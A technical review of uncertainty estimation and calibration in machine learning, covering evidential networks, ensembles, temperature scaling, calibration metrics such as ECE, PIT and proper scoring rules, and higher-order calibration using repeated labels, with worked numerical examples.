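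Evidential classifiers counter it with a penalty that pulls the parameters of the wrong classes back towards 1. For the dog photograph, the penalty is zero for (8, 1, 1), whose wrong-class parameters are already 1, and positive for (80, 10, 10). *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* describes a version that gradually increases the weight of this penalty during training. The final Φ then depends partly on a schedule the modeller chose, so a Φ of 100 doesn't mean the network has seen 100 similar photographs.

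In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) say the difficulty arises because no dataset labels each photograph with the correct αₖ. They replace the probability distribution with a possibility function, which has a maximum of 1 but need not integrate to 1. A network has a higher possibility the better it fits the training data. The possibility of a set of class probabilities is the highest possibility of any network that would predict it.

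If a coin lands heads in 6 of 10 tosses, such a function assigns possibility 1 to the best-fitting chance of heads, 0.6, and possibility 0.82 to a fair coin. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the possibility of a fair coin is about 2 in a billion. The function narrows as evidence accumulates, but it isn't a meta-distribution, and a forecaster can't average over it in the usual way to get a predictive distribution.

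### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts. Its meta-distribution gives equal weight to each member's prediction, and averaging those predictions gives the predictive distribution. If three members predict noon temperatures of 19, 20 and 21 °C, each with σ = 2 °C, the average σ² is 4 and the variance of the centres is 0.67, so the total variance is 4.67. If members agree on the centre but not on σ, their average is a scale mixture with a bounded σ.

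Each ensemble member minimises its own loss, and the standard method doesn't set how much the members should disagree. Their predictions are usually similar where there are many training cases and can differ where there are few. But the members may also make the same mistake, since they have the same design and training data. Detlefsen and colleagues point out that the members' errors are correlated and that it is unclear how much this biases the uncertainty estimate.

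A Bayesian neural network starts from a distribution over its weights w, the numbers that training adjusts. Given the training data D, its prediction is:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

No one can calculate this integral exactly for a large network. *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) uses a common approximation that gives every weight its own bell curve. The loss has one term for how poorly the sampled networks fit the data and another for how far the bell curves move from the distributions assumed before training. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights from the curves and averages their outputs. Another approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of one network on each run.

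This approach links the meta-distribution to the data in a way that an evidential output doesn't. More data rule out more sets of weights, so the predictions should converge. But the approximations can undermine this link. Xu and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which networks like theirs often became overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and they attribute the problem to the approximation.

Evidential outputs and ensembles also differ in how they handle many cases together. An evidential loss treats each case as having its own independently drawn σ, while an ensemble behaves more as if all the cases shared one σ, because each member makes predictions for all of them. Someone using an ensemble to estimate the chance of several large errors should therefore calculate that chance for each member, then average the results.

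### Temperature as an unknown

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training. Wang gives the formula for the probability of class i, where the g's are the classifier's raw scores, or logits:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/T)

The modeller chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on cases the classifier hasn't trained on. Dividing every score by T doesn't change their order, so the classifier still picks the same labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method the simplest and often the most effective of those it tested.

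*Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) extends temperature scaling to any predictive distribution by raising its density to the power 1/T and normalizing the result. For a normal distribution, this leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies σ by √T. A meta-distribution over T therefore gives one over σ, and averaging the normal distributions over it produces a scale mixture.

"Temperature" can also mean a setting on the distribution over a Bayesian network's weights, as in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). This setting controls the balance between the data and the prior assumptions. Raising it changes how much networks sampled from the distribution disagree, while the T in temperature scaling changes how confident each prediction is.

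For a classifier with two labels, let z be the difference between their raw scores and T the temperature. The stated probability that the preferred label is wrong is 1/(1 + e^(z/T)). If z = 6 and T = 2, it is 4.7%. If T is instead equally likely to be 1 or 3, the error probability is 0.25% at T = 1 and 11.9% at T = 3, which averages to 6.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of z and gives the single temperature that would produce the same average.

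| z | T = 2 | Even mix of T = 1 and T = 3 | Equivalent single T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 22.9% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 2.19 |
| 12 | 0.25% | 0.90% | 2.55 |
| 20 | 0.0045% | 0.064% | 2.72 |

At high confidence, almost all of the chance of error comes from the largest temperature, T = 3, because T = 1 gives almost none. The equivalent temperature therefore approaches 3 as z grows. When z is small, the mix is more confident than T = 2. As with bell curves, averaging moves probability towards both extremes, and no single temperature matches the mix at every z.

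The error probability also depends on the shape of the meta-distribution. If 1/T follows a gamma distribution, the error probability eventually falls as a power of z instead of exponentially. If that distribution has a mean of 1/2 and a relative spread of 50%, the error probability at z = 20 is still about 0.6%, more than 100 times what it is when T is fixed at 2.

A modeller also needs a reason to give T a wide distribution. If the true T is 2 and all the cases have z near 6, the relative standard error of 1/T is about 16% with 100 cases, 5% with 1,000 and 1.4% with 12,500. Sampling error alone therefore doesn't justify a wide distribution when the calibration set is large. A more important reason may be that the right T varies between cases, and more data won't remove that variation if the model uses one temperature for everything.

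Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that a single temperature can work poorly when classes overlap. For the networks they study, its performance worsens as the overlap grows and, with many classes, approaches that of random guessing. They also show that a different way of training can avoid this problem.

### Fixed mixes and individual temperatures

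One way to allow for varying temperatures is to mix predictions made at different temperatures in fixed proportions. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) describes an existing method that takes a weighted average of three predictions: one at a fitted temperature, one at T = 1, and one at infinite temperature, which gives every class the same probability. The infinite-temperature prediction sets a minimum for the stated chance of error. If it has a weight of 2% and there are 1,000 classes, that minimum is about 2%, however large the raw scores are.

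Tomani and colleagues propose predicting a separate temperature, T, for each input. A small network with two hidden layers of five nodes each takes the classifier's ten largest raw scores, in sorted order, and outputs T. Training minimises the squared error of the resulting probabilities. The classifier's choice of label again stays the same.

They compared the methods by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs, the error was 6.26% without correction, 1.85% with a single temperature, 1.35% with the fixed mix and 1.34% with individual temperatures. For a VGG19 classifier on CIFAR-100, it was 3.64% with a single temperature, 2.11% with the fixed mix and 0.82% with individual temperatures. The fixed mix therefore gave almost all of the improvement of individual temperatures over a single temperature on ImageNet,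 but only about half of it on CIFAR-100.

A fixed mix uses the same meta-distribution for every input, as if nothing about an input showed which temperature is right, while an individual temperature leaves no meta-distribution because it treats T as completely determined by the raw scores. A combined method could predict a distribution over T for each input, which would be wide only where the input gave little information about T.

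Predicting a temperature for each observation can work almost as well as integrating over the uncertainty in full. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) compared the two on a two-class task with observations of differing quality. The average log penalty was 0.646 with a single temperature, 0.584 with a temperature that varied smoothly with quality, and 0.583 with full integration, so the smooth temperature achieved about 98% of full integration's improvement over a single temperature. The test favoured the smooth temperature because its formula could represent the correct adjustment exactly, which a modeller can't normally count on.

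Temperature scaling also interacts with ensembles, because averaging the members' predictions changes confidence. Suppose there are two labels, and one member gives A 90% while another gives B 80%. The members' average confidence is 85%, but the ensemble gives A only 55%. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that correcting each member's temperature can improve the members without improving the ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) recommends averaging the members first and then fitting one temperature to the result. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also considers different temperatures for different regions of the ensemble's predictions.

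### Sharing information between domains

The right temperature may depend on where the data come from. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 20 hospitals that use the same diagnostic model but have different patients and machines. A temperature that works on the pooled data may be wrong for every hospital. The model should also give useful confidence at a 21st hospital that has just adopted it.

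The simplest approach is still to fit one temperature to all the domains, which *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses as a baseline. Yu and colleagues instead proceed in three steps:

1. They fit a separate temperature to each domain.
2. They label every case with its domain's temperature and fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the features the classifier has extracted.
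3. For a new case, they predict the temperature from its features, without needing to know its domain.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, which contains ordinary photographs and 75 distorted versions of them, such as blurred or noisy images. For one classifier, the average calibration error within each domain fell from 5.8% with a single temperature to 3.8%. On new kinds of distortion, it fell from 5.7% to 4.6%. The improvement was larger on microscope images of cells from new experiments, where the error fell from 13.8% to 5.3%. They expect the method to work best when a new domain resembles at least one of the old ones.

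A temperature fitted separately to each domain is unreliable when the domain is small. In a test with photographs of landmarks, Yu and colleagues left out every domain with fewer than 300 cases. A hierarchical model can keep such domains by combining each one's own data with information from the others. Suppose temperatures across hospitals have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A small hospital's own data give an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1. The weight on that estimate is 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 20%, so the combined estimate is 2.2. For a large hospital with the same estimate but a standard error of 0.1, the weight is 96% and the combined estimate is 2.96.

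*Clustered Calibration* (2025) uses this idea for groups of similar cases that it finds automatically. It first fits one correction to all the data, then one for each group, with a penalty for moving away from the common correction. If the correction is a temperature, the penalty is λ(Tₖ − T₀)², where Tₖ is the group's temperature and T₀ is the common one. This is equivalent to fitting with a meta-distribution in which the group temperatures follow a bell curve around T₀ with variance 1/(2λ). The method then predicts with the single most probable Tₖ instead of averaging over the meta-distribution. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) similarly moves unstable estimates for small groups towards a common value, but it adjusts the weight of the data in a Bayesian analysis.

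Which parameters a hierarchical model shares across groups limits the errors it can correct. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adjusts forecasts from nine sources of questions. It converts each probability to a logit, multiplies it by a common slope, which acts as 1/T, and adds an offset for the source. The offset can raise or lower all the probabilities from one source, but because the slope is shared, the model can't separately correct a source whose high probabilities are too high and whose low ones are too low.

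A fully Bayesian version keeps the uncertainty about each group. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) corrects the scores that a language model gives to texts under different marking schemes. Each scheme has its own intercept, slope and σ, all drawn from distributions that the schemes share. As few as five human-marked examples can then be useful for one scheme, although they would barely constrain its slope on their own. If most of the resulting distribution over a scheme's slope lies below about 0.3, the paper advises checking the language model's instructions instead of correcting its scores, because the scores have almost no relation to human marks.

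The same approach would give a new hospital a distribution over T before it had any data of its own. With the figures above, that distribution would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If we represent it by equal chances of 1.5 and 2.5, the error probability at z = 12 is 0.42%, compared with 0.25% if the hospital used the average temperature. The distribution would narrow as the hospital accumulated its own cases. But the initial standard deviation comes from the hospitals already in the data, so it would be too small for a hospital that differed from them in some new way.

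## How is the calibration of a prediction measured?

Most of the temperature-scaling studies above judged their corrections by expected calibration error, which summarises a classifier's miscalibration in one number. Tests for predicted quantities such as temperatures have to check the shape of a whole distribution. Both kinds of test have trouble with the rare, large errors that a meta-distribution is meant to allow for.

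### Expected calibration error

A classifier seldom states exactly the same confidence twice, so an analyst sorts its predictions into bins of similar confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 200 photographs:

| Cases | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 32 | 64% | 4 points |
| 50 | 80% | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 100 | 95% | 85 | 85% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal. Here the first bin lies above it, which means underconfidence, and the other two lie below it, which means overconfidence.

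The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy − confidence|

This gives 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points. Wang lists several variants of the ECE. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 10 points here. The classwise version also checks the probabilities of labels the classifier didn't choose. If a classifier gives a photograph 70% for dog, 25% for wolf and 5% for fox, the ordinary ECE checks only the 70%.

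The expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration, so a forecaster who says 50% every day in a place where it rains every other day has a perfect ECE of zero. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

### The choice of bins

Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. Suppose the top bin in the example contains 50 cases with an average confidence of 91%, of which 47 are correct, and 50 with an average confidence of 99%, of which 38 are correct. The first group is underconfident by 3 points and the second is overconfident by 23. Putting the two groups in separate bins raises the ECE from 8.5 to 10 points. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can reduce the apparent calibration error but never increase it.

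Limited data can also make ECE too high, because each bin's accuracy varies by chance and taking absolute values turns every deviation into a positive gap. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the bins in the table would still have an average ECE of about 3.4 points with 200 cases and about 0.3 points with 20,000.

Narrower bins reduce the cancellation, but each contains fewer cases. According to *Why Constants Matter*, once the bins are narrow enough to reveal an error, the signal-to-noise ratio of a calibration test is proportional to the number of cases divided by the square root of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 40 therefore requires twice as many cases for the same ratio. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) studies a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. It finds a bias that an analyst can't remove, but the bias becomes negligible in large samples if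 the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

Researchers use several rules to choose the bins. Adaptive ECE gives every bin the same number of cases. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Even with these rules, two published ECE values are not comparable if they were computed with different bins or sample sizes. When chance alone produces a difference of three points, a one-point difference between two classifiers is little evidence that one is better calibrated.

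### Measures without bins

Even without binning, a tiny change in the forecasts can change the ECE abruptly. Suppose the forecaster who always says 50% begins to say 50.1% before wet days and 49.9% before dry ones. It rains on all the 50.1% days and none of the 49.9% days, so the ECE jumps from zero to almost 50 points, even though the forecasts are, if anything, slightly better.

The distance from calibration avoids this jump by measuring how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated, which is 0.1 points in this example. The smooth calibration error is a related measure that is easier to estimate. It multiplies each difference between outcome and prediction by a weight that can change only gradually with the prediction, then averages the results, using the weights that make this average largest. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) explains that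 a small smooth calibration error guarantees a small distance from calibration, and also limits the ECE if the real frequency changes continuously with the stated probability.

*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a recalibration function, fitted on separate cases, that predicts the actual frequency behind each stated probability. For an error based on absolute gaps, this function only has to be right about whether each prediction is too high or too low. Where it gets the direction wrong, the resulting bias is proportional to the model's miscalibration there.

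The kernel calibration error applies to both classifiers and models that predict quantities. *Calibration tests beyond classification* pairs each prediction with the real outcome and with an outcome simulated from the prediction. If the model is calibrated, the two sets of pairs follow the same distribution. The test compares the sets using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two pairs are, so the analyst must choose a kernel instead of bins.

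### Coverage at several levels

For predicted quantities, the simplest test is to count how many outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. The analyst then uses the binomial distribution to calculate a range for the real coverage, as for the forecaster with 60 hits out of 100, and checks whether that range includes the stated level.

Checking coverage at one level isn't enough, because it can be right at 95% and wrong at other levels. Suppose a model states a normal distribution with σ = 1 for every case, but the errors follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance.

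| Interval | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| ±1.96 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| ±3 | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| ±3.29 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The model passes the test at 95% but has too many small errors and too many very large ones. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, treats the agreement at 95% as an advantage. If the stated variance is right, intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations contain close to 95% of outcomes for any Student-t distribution with more than three degrees of freedom. An analyst can therefore test the overall width without knowing how heavy the tails are, but learns almost nothing about the tails from the test.

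Pernot applied it to 33 sets of predictions of materials' properties whose uncertainties had already been recalibrated. He excluded ten sets as too heavy-tailed to test. Of the other 23, 18 passed at 95%, and the five that failed had slightly too much coverage. But in all 33 sets, intervals of one standard deviation contained more outcomes than their 67% target, as in the first row of the table.

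*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) points out that if every outcome falls inside its 95% interval, coverage doesn't show how much too wide the intervals are. They could be twice or a hundred times the right width.

### The probability integral transform

An analyst can check every level at once by calculating where each outcome falls in its predictive distribution. If F is the cumulative distribution, the probability the model gives to values up to a certain point, then the probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is:

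u = F(y)

For a temperature forecast of 20 °C with σ = 2 °C, an outcome of 23 °C is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre, so u = 0.93. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of u is flat between 0 and 1.

A U-shaped histogram means that the predictive distributions are too narrow, and a hump-shaped one means that they are too wide (*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, 2012). The next table gives the share of outcomes in four parts of the histogram for a normal forecast with different faults.

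| Fault | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Highest thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| centre too low by half of σ | 3.7% | 17.7% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| true σ is 1.5 times the stated one | 19.6% | 13.4% | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| true σ is two thirds of the stated one | 2.7% | 29.6% | 2.7% | 0.0002% |
| right variance, Student-t errors | 7.2% | 26.2% | 7.2% | 0.6% |

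The last row describes the same heavy-tailed errors as before. The highest thousandth contains six times as many outcomes as it should, but this excess is visible only in very narrow bars at the two ends of a histogram, which need a long record to fill. A ten-bar histogram would have a hump, so an analyst might conclude that the forecasts are too wide and make them narrower.

Errors that cancel across cases can leave the histogram flat, as with Hamill's three students. *Calibration tests beyond classification* gives another example, in which a straight line with normal errors was fitted to 100 points. On 50 new points the predicted quantiles looked nearly calibrated, but the kernel test rejected the model at the 5% level.

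*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes separate checks for extreme outcomes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) divides them into two conditions. Outcomes should exceed a high threshold t as often as the forecasts state, and those that do should have an even spread of conditional PIT values:

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of +2, the model predicts that 2.3% of errors will exceed the threshold, and 2.4% do, so the first condition is nearly met. But it predicts that only 6% of the errors above +2 will also exceed +3, and 28% do. The model therefore greatly underestimates the size of large errors, even though it predicts their frequency well.

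### Squared errors and heavy tails

Many studies of machine-learning predictions use variances instead of intervals. For a prediction with uncertainty u and error E, the standardised error is Z = E/u. When the uncertainties are right, the average of Z² is 1. An average of 4 suggests that the uncertainties are about half the size they should be.

Another statistic, the relative calibration error, compares totals:

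RCE = (RMV − RMSE) / RMV

Here RMV is the square root of the average u², and RMSE is the square root of the average E². The target is zero. A positive value means the stated uncertainties are too large overall, and a negative value means they are too small.

The mean squared standardised error and the RCE can disagree. Suppose a model states uncertainties of 1, 2 and 4 and makes errors of 1, 3 and 2. The squared standardised errors are 1, 2.25 and 0.25, and their mean is 1.17, so the uncertainties look slightly too small. But the RMV is 2.65 and the RMSE is 2.16, which gives an RCE of 0.18, so the uncertainties look too large. The measures disagree because the prediction with an uncertainty of 4 dominates the RCE but adds little to the mean squared standardised error.

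Three cases are too few to judge calibration, and with heavy tails even a large dataset can be too small. The standard error of the mean of Z² over n cases is √((kurtosis − 1)/n). With 5,000 cases, this is 0.02 if Z is normal. If Z has a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, its kurtosis is infinite, and so is the standard error. About 5% of such datasets would contain an error more than 20 times its stated uncertainty, which alone would add at least 0.08 to the average. Most would contain no such error, so their averages tend to be slightly below 1.

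Pernot's earlier *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) measured this effect. He simulated data that were calibrated by construction, with 1,000 datasets of 5,000 cases for each setting. When the errors had heavy tails, the RCE was too high on average (its correct value was zero). The mean of Z² was more stable and was clearly wrong only in the most extreme setting, where Z had three degrees of freedom. Pernot also calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, redrawing cases from the dataset many times to see how much the statistic varies. These intervals became unreliable under similar conditions.

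He then tested nine published datasets of chemical and physical predictions with recalibrated uncertainties. The RCE and the mean of Z² gave conflicting results on whether five of them were calibrated. The largest, with 13,885 cases, had an RCE of −0.26, meaning that the overall error was 26% larger than stated, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to just below zero. Its mean of Z² was 0.97, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.01, so the dataset was calibrated by that measure. In another set, the RCE was compatible with zero, but the mean of Z² was 1.23, well outside the range that chance would explain. Removing the 5% of cases with the largest stated uncertainties brought the two measures noticeably closer in three of the five sets.

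Pernot fitted a Student-t model to each of nine sets of standardised errors (Z), and four of the fits had fewer than four degrees of freedom. If those fits are accurate, the mean of Z² has no finite standard error for those four sets.

Sorting cases into bins by stated uncertainty makes the uncertainties within each bin similar, but the errors can still have heavy tails. This problem also affects the expected normalised calibration error, a popular measure that averages the absolute RCE over such bins. The measure also has no fixed target value, because even a calibrated model's score depends on the data and the bins.

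The right test depends on why the errors have heavy tails. If σ varies between cases and the model states the right σ each time, the errors have heavy tails but the standardised errors are normal. The mean of Z² then works well, while the RCE may not. If σ is still uncertain after the model has stated its estimate, the standardised errors also have heavy tails, and both measures become less reliable. A meta-distribution over σ predicts the second case. An analyst can test such a model by calculating the PIT from the full Student-t distribution or other scale mixture, which doesn't require the distribution to have a finite variance. Pernot likewise considers moving from standard deviations to intervals or distributions the most promising solution.

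### Log score and ranked probability score

Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, stress that scoring rules compare forecasts with each other, whereas a PIT histogram checks one model in absolute terms. A score measures calibration and sharpness together. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared difference between probability and outcome. It can be split exactly into a calibration part and a part for how well the forecasts separate the cases. In the place where it rains every other day, both forecasters have a calibration part of zero, but the one who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while the one who is always right has a score of 0.

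For quantities, the two most common proper scoring rules are the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lower is better for both:

log score = −log f(y)

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here f is the predictive density, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when x is at least the outcome y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function at the actual outcome, integrated over all x. For a forecast that gives a single value with certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

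The table compares a standard normal forecast with a Student-t forecast that has four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.

| Error | Log score, normal | Log score, Student-t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2.71 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 5.9 | 4.44 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.1 | 9.44 | 9.27 |

When the error is zero, the normal forecast has a small advantage under both scores. One error of 5 cancels the advantage from about 120 errors of zero under the log score, but from only about five under the CRPS. Doubling the error from 5 to 10 increases the log-score gap from 7.5 to 42 but barely changes the CRPS gap. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) gives the formula that explains this. The CRPS changes with the outcome y at a rate of 2F(y) − 1, which is close to 1 far above the centre, whatever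 the forecast's tails are like.

A few cases can therefore decide a comparison by log score. This isn't necessarily a fault, since large errors are the main evidence about the tails, and a standard normal distribution produces an error beyond ±5 less than once in a million cases. But a misplaced decimal point has the same effect as a real extreme. Leaving out the few largest errors shows whether the ranking depends on them. If it does, it's worth checking whether those errors are genuine.

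Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give an example where an outlier leads to a questionable choice between two models. Each model predicts two quantities. Both centre their first forecast exactly on the outcome, but the first model's forecast is ten times sharper, with σ = 0.01 against 0.1. Both miss the second outcome by more than five standard deviations. The second model's forecast there is slightly wider and its centre slightly closer to the outcome, which is enough to give it the better (lower) overall score on both rules, 6.38 against 6.42 on the log score and 1.97 against 2.02 on the CRPS.

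The CRPS also gives more weight to cases with a large σ. If a model misstates every σ by 10%, a case with σ = 1 adds ten times as much to the resulting loss as a case with σ = 0.1. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that removes this dependence and would rank the first model higher in their example. They note that users sometimes want the extra weight on large-scale cases, as when counting disease cases in counties of different sizes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) also describes a version of the scaled score for extreme events.

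When errors are normal and the stated σ is wrong by a factor of two, the log score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, while the CRPS does the reverse. If the true σ is 1, stating 0.5 raises the average log score by 0.81, and stating 2 raises it by 0.32. The corresponding increases in the CRPS are 0.046 and 0.092. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also finds the log score good at exposing forecasts that are too certain.

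No proper scoring rule can determine whether a forecast's far tail is correct. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can always score almost as well as the right one. For example, if the errors are normal, a forecaster could mix one part in a million of a Student-t distribution into a normal forecast. The average log score would worsen by at most a millionth, but the forecast probability of an error beyond ±10 would rise from about 1.5 in 10²³ to nearly 6 in 10 billion.

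### Groups of cases and rare misses

An analyst can apply these tests to a full record or to parts of it. Testing the parts is useful because a model that is calibrated over a whole year may still be overconfident every winter.

*Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) distinguishes two group-wise checks. Consistency means the model is calibrated at every level of stated uncertainty, so its narrow intervals are as trustworthy as its wide ones. Adaptivity means it is calibrated for different kinds of input, such as each hospital or season. A model can have one without the other. When Pernot divided each of the 18 materials datasets that passed his coverage test into 20 groups by stated uncertainty, most datasets were reasonably consistent. In the worst dataset, four of the 20 groups failed, and uncertainties between 0.2 and 0.3 seemed systematically too small.

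Each group has fewer cases, so its measured coverage is less certain. With 50 cases, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. A stricter threshold for each group reduces these false alarms but makes real errors harder to detect.

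Checking high coverage levels takes far more data. A correct 99.9% interval misses once in 1,000 cases on average, and 37% of records of that length contain no misses. If an analyst sees no misses in 1,000 cases, the real miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, three times the stated rate. Concluding at the same confidence level that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

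An analyst needs about 9,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that a 99.9% interval misses 0.2% of outcomes instead of 0.1%, while keeping the false-alarm rate below 5%. Detecting a doubled miss rate in a 95% interval takes fewer than 200. Larger errors also take fewer cases to detect. The 99.9% interval in the heavy-tailed example misses nearly 1% of outcomes, so 1,000 cases would contain nine or ten misses on average instead of one. But testing a 99.9% interval for a doubled miss rate in each of 20 groups would take about 180,000 independent cases.

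## Can the distribution over the calibration itself be checked?

Coverage, PIT histograms and scores all compare a predictive distribution with outcomes. A meta-distribution also describes how much the true probabilities vary among cases that receive the same prediction. Second-order calibration means that this described spread matches the real one. Checking it takes a different kind of data, because no one observes a true probability directly.

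### One label per case

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance for each scan in a large set. Every scan might be ambiguous, with a true probability of 50%. Or half the scans might clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which. If each scan has only one label, half the labels are positive in both cases, so adding more scans doesn't help tell the two cases apart.

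Training runs into the same obstacle. Suppose a model reports a meta-distribution Q for these scans and receives a penalty L(Q, y), where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. If the true probability p varies between scans with a mean of p̄, the average penalty is:

E[p L(Q, 1) + (1 − p) L(Q, 0)] = p̄ L(Q, 1) + (1 − p̄) L(Q, 0)

The right-hand side contains the mean of p but not its spread. Both sets of scans therefore have the same best report, whatever penalty the designer chooses. The reported spread then depends on the penalty, as it does in evidential networks. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues credit Bengs and colleagues with proving, in papers from 2022 and 2023, that many methods of predicting distributions over distributions don't reward faithful reports of uncertainty.

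The calculation above assumes that each penalty depends on only one label and that the model can't distinguish the scans in the set. Collecting a second label removes the first assumption.

### Two labels per case

Suppose two doctors label each scan independently. For a scan with probability p, both labels are positive with probability p². The share of double positives in the set is therefore the average of p², and the variance of p follows:

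Var(p) = E[p²] − E[p]²

| | Every p is 1/2 | Half the p are 0, half are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 50% | 50% |
| Two positives | 25% | 50% |
| Two negatives | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Variance of p | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

Pairs also solve the training problem, because the average penalty depends on p² as well as p. If half the scans are clear positives and half are clear negatives, a model that gives each of the four possible pairs a 25% chance has an average log penalty of log 4, or 1.39. A model that gives 50% to two positives and 50% to two negatives has an average penalty of 0.69. If the scans are all ambiguous, the second model's penalty becomes infinite the first time two doctors disagree.

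The two cases in the table are easy to tell apart, but smaller spreads take many pairs to detect. If the mean is 50% and the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two labels agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. An analyst needs nearly 4,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. For a standard deviation of 5 points, the analyst needs about 62,000.

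Pairs of labels can be used to estimate the variance of p but not the shape of its distribution. Suppose that in one set of scans, p is 0.3 for half and 0.7 for the other half. In a second set, p is 0.5 for 84% of scans, 0 for 8% and 1 for 8%. Both sets have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and in both, 29% of scans get two positive labels. But 16% of the scans in the second set have a certain answer, while none in the first do. Four labels per scan would distinguish the sets, since all four agree 24.8% of the time in the first and 26.5% in the second.

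### Longer snapshots

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated when each meta-distribution it predicts matches the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs that receive that prediction. They prove, without any assumption about how the data arise, that the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average for those inputs. An analyst can't test higher-order calibration directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker version for each k, in which the predicted distribution of k-snapshots (k independent labels for one input) matches the observed one. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and each additional label reveals one more moment of the true probability p (the average of p², then p³, and so on).

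The label frequencies in a short snapshot vary more than the true probabilities do. If every p is 1/2, a pair of labels gives a frequency of 0 in 25% of cases, 1/2 in 50% and 1 in 25%. The variance of these frequencies is 0.125, although the true variance is zero. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a bound that, for yes-or-no labels, limits the average distortion to 35 percentage points for pairs and 7 points for snapshots of 50. An analyst with short snapshots should therefore calculate the moments, as in the formula for Var(p), instead of reading the frequencies as probabilities.

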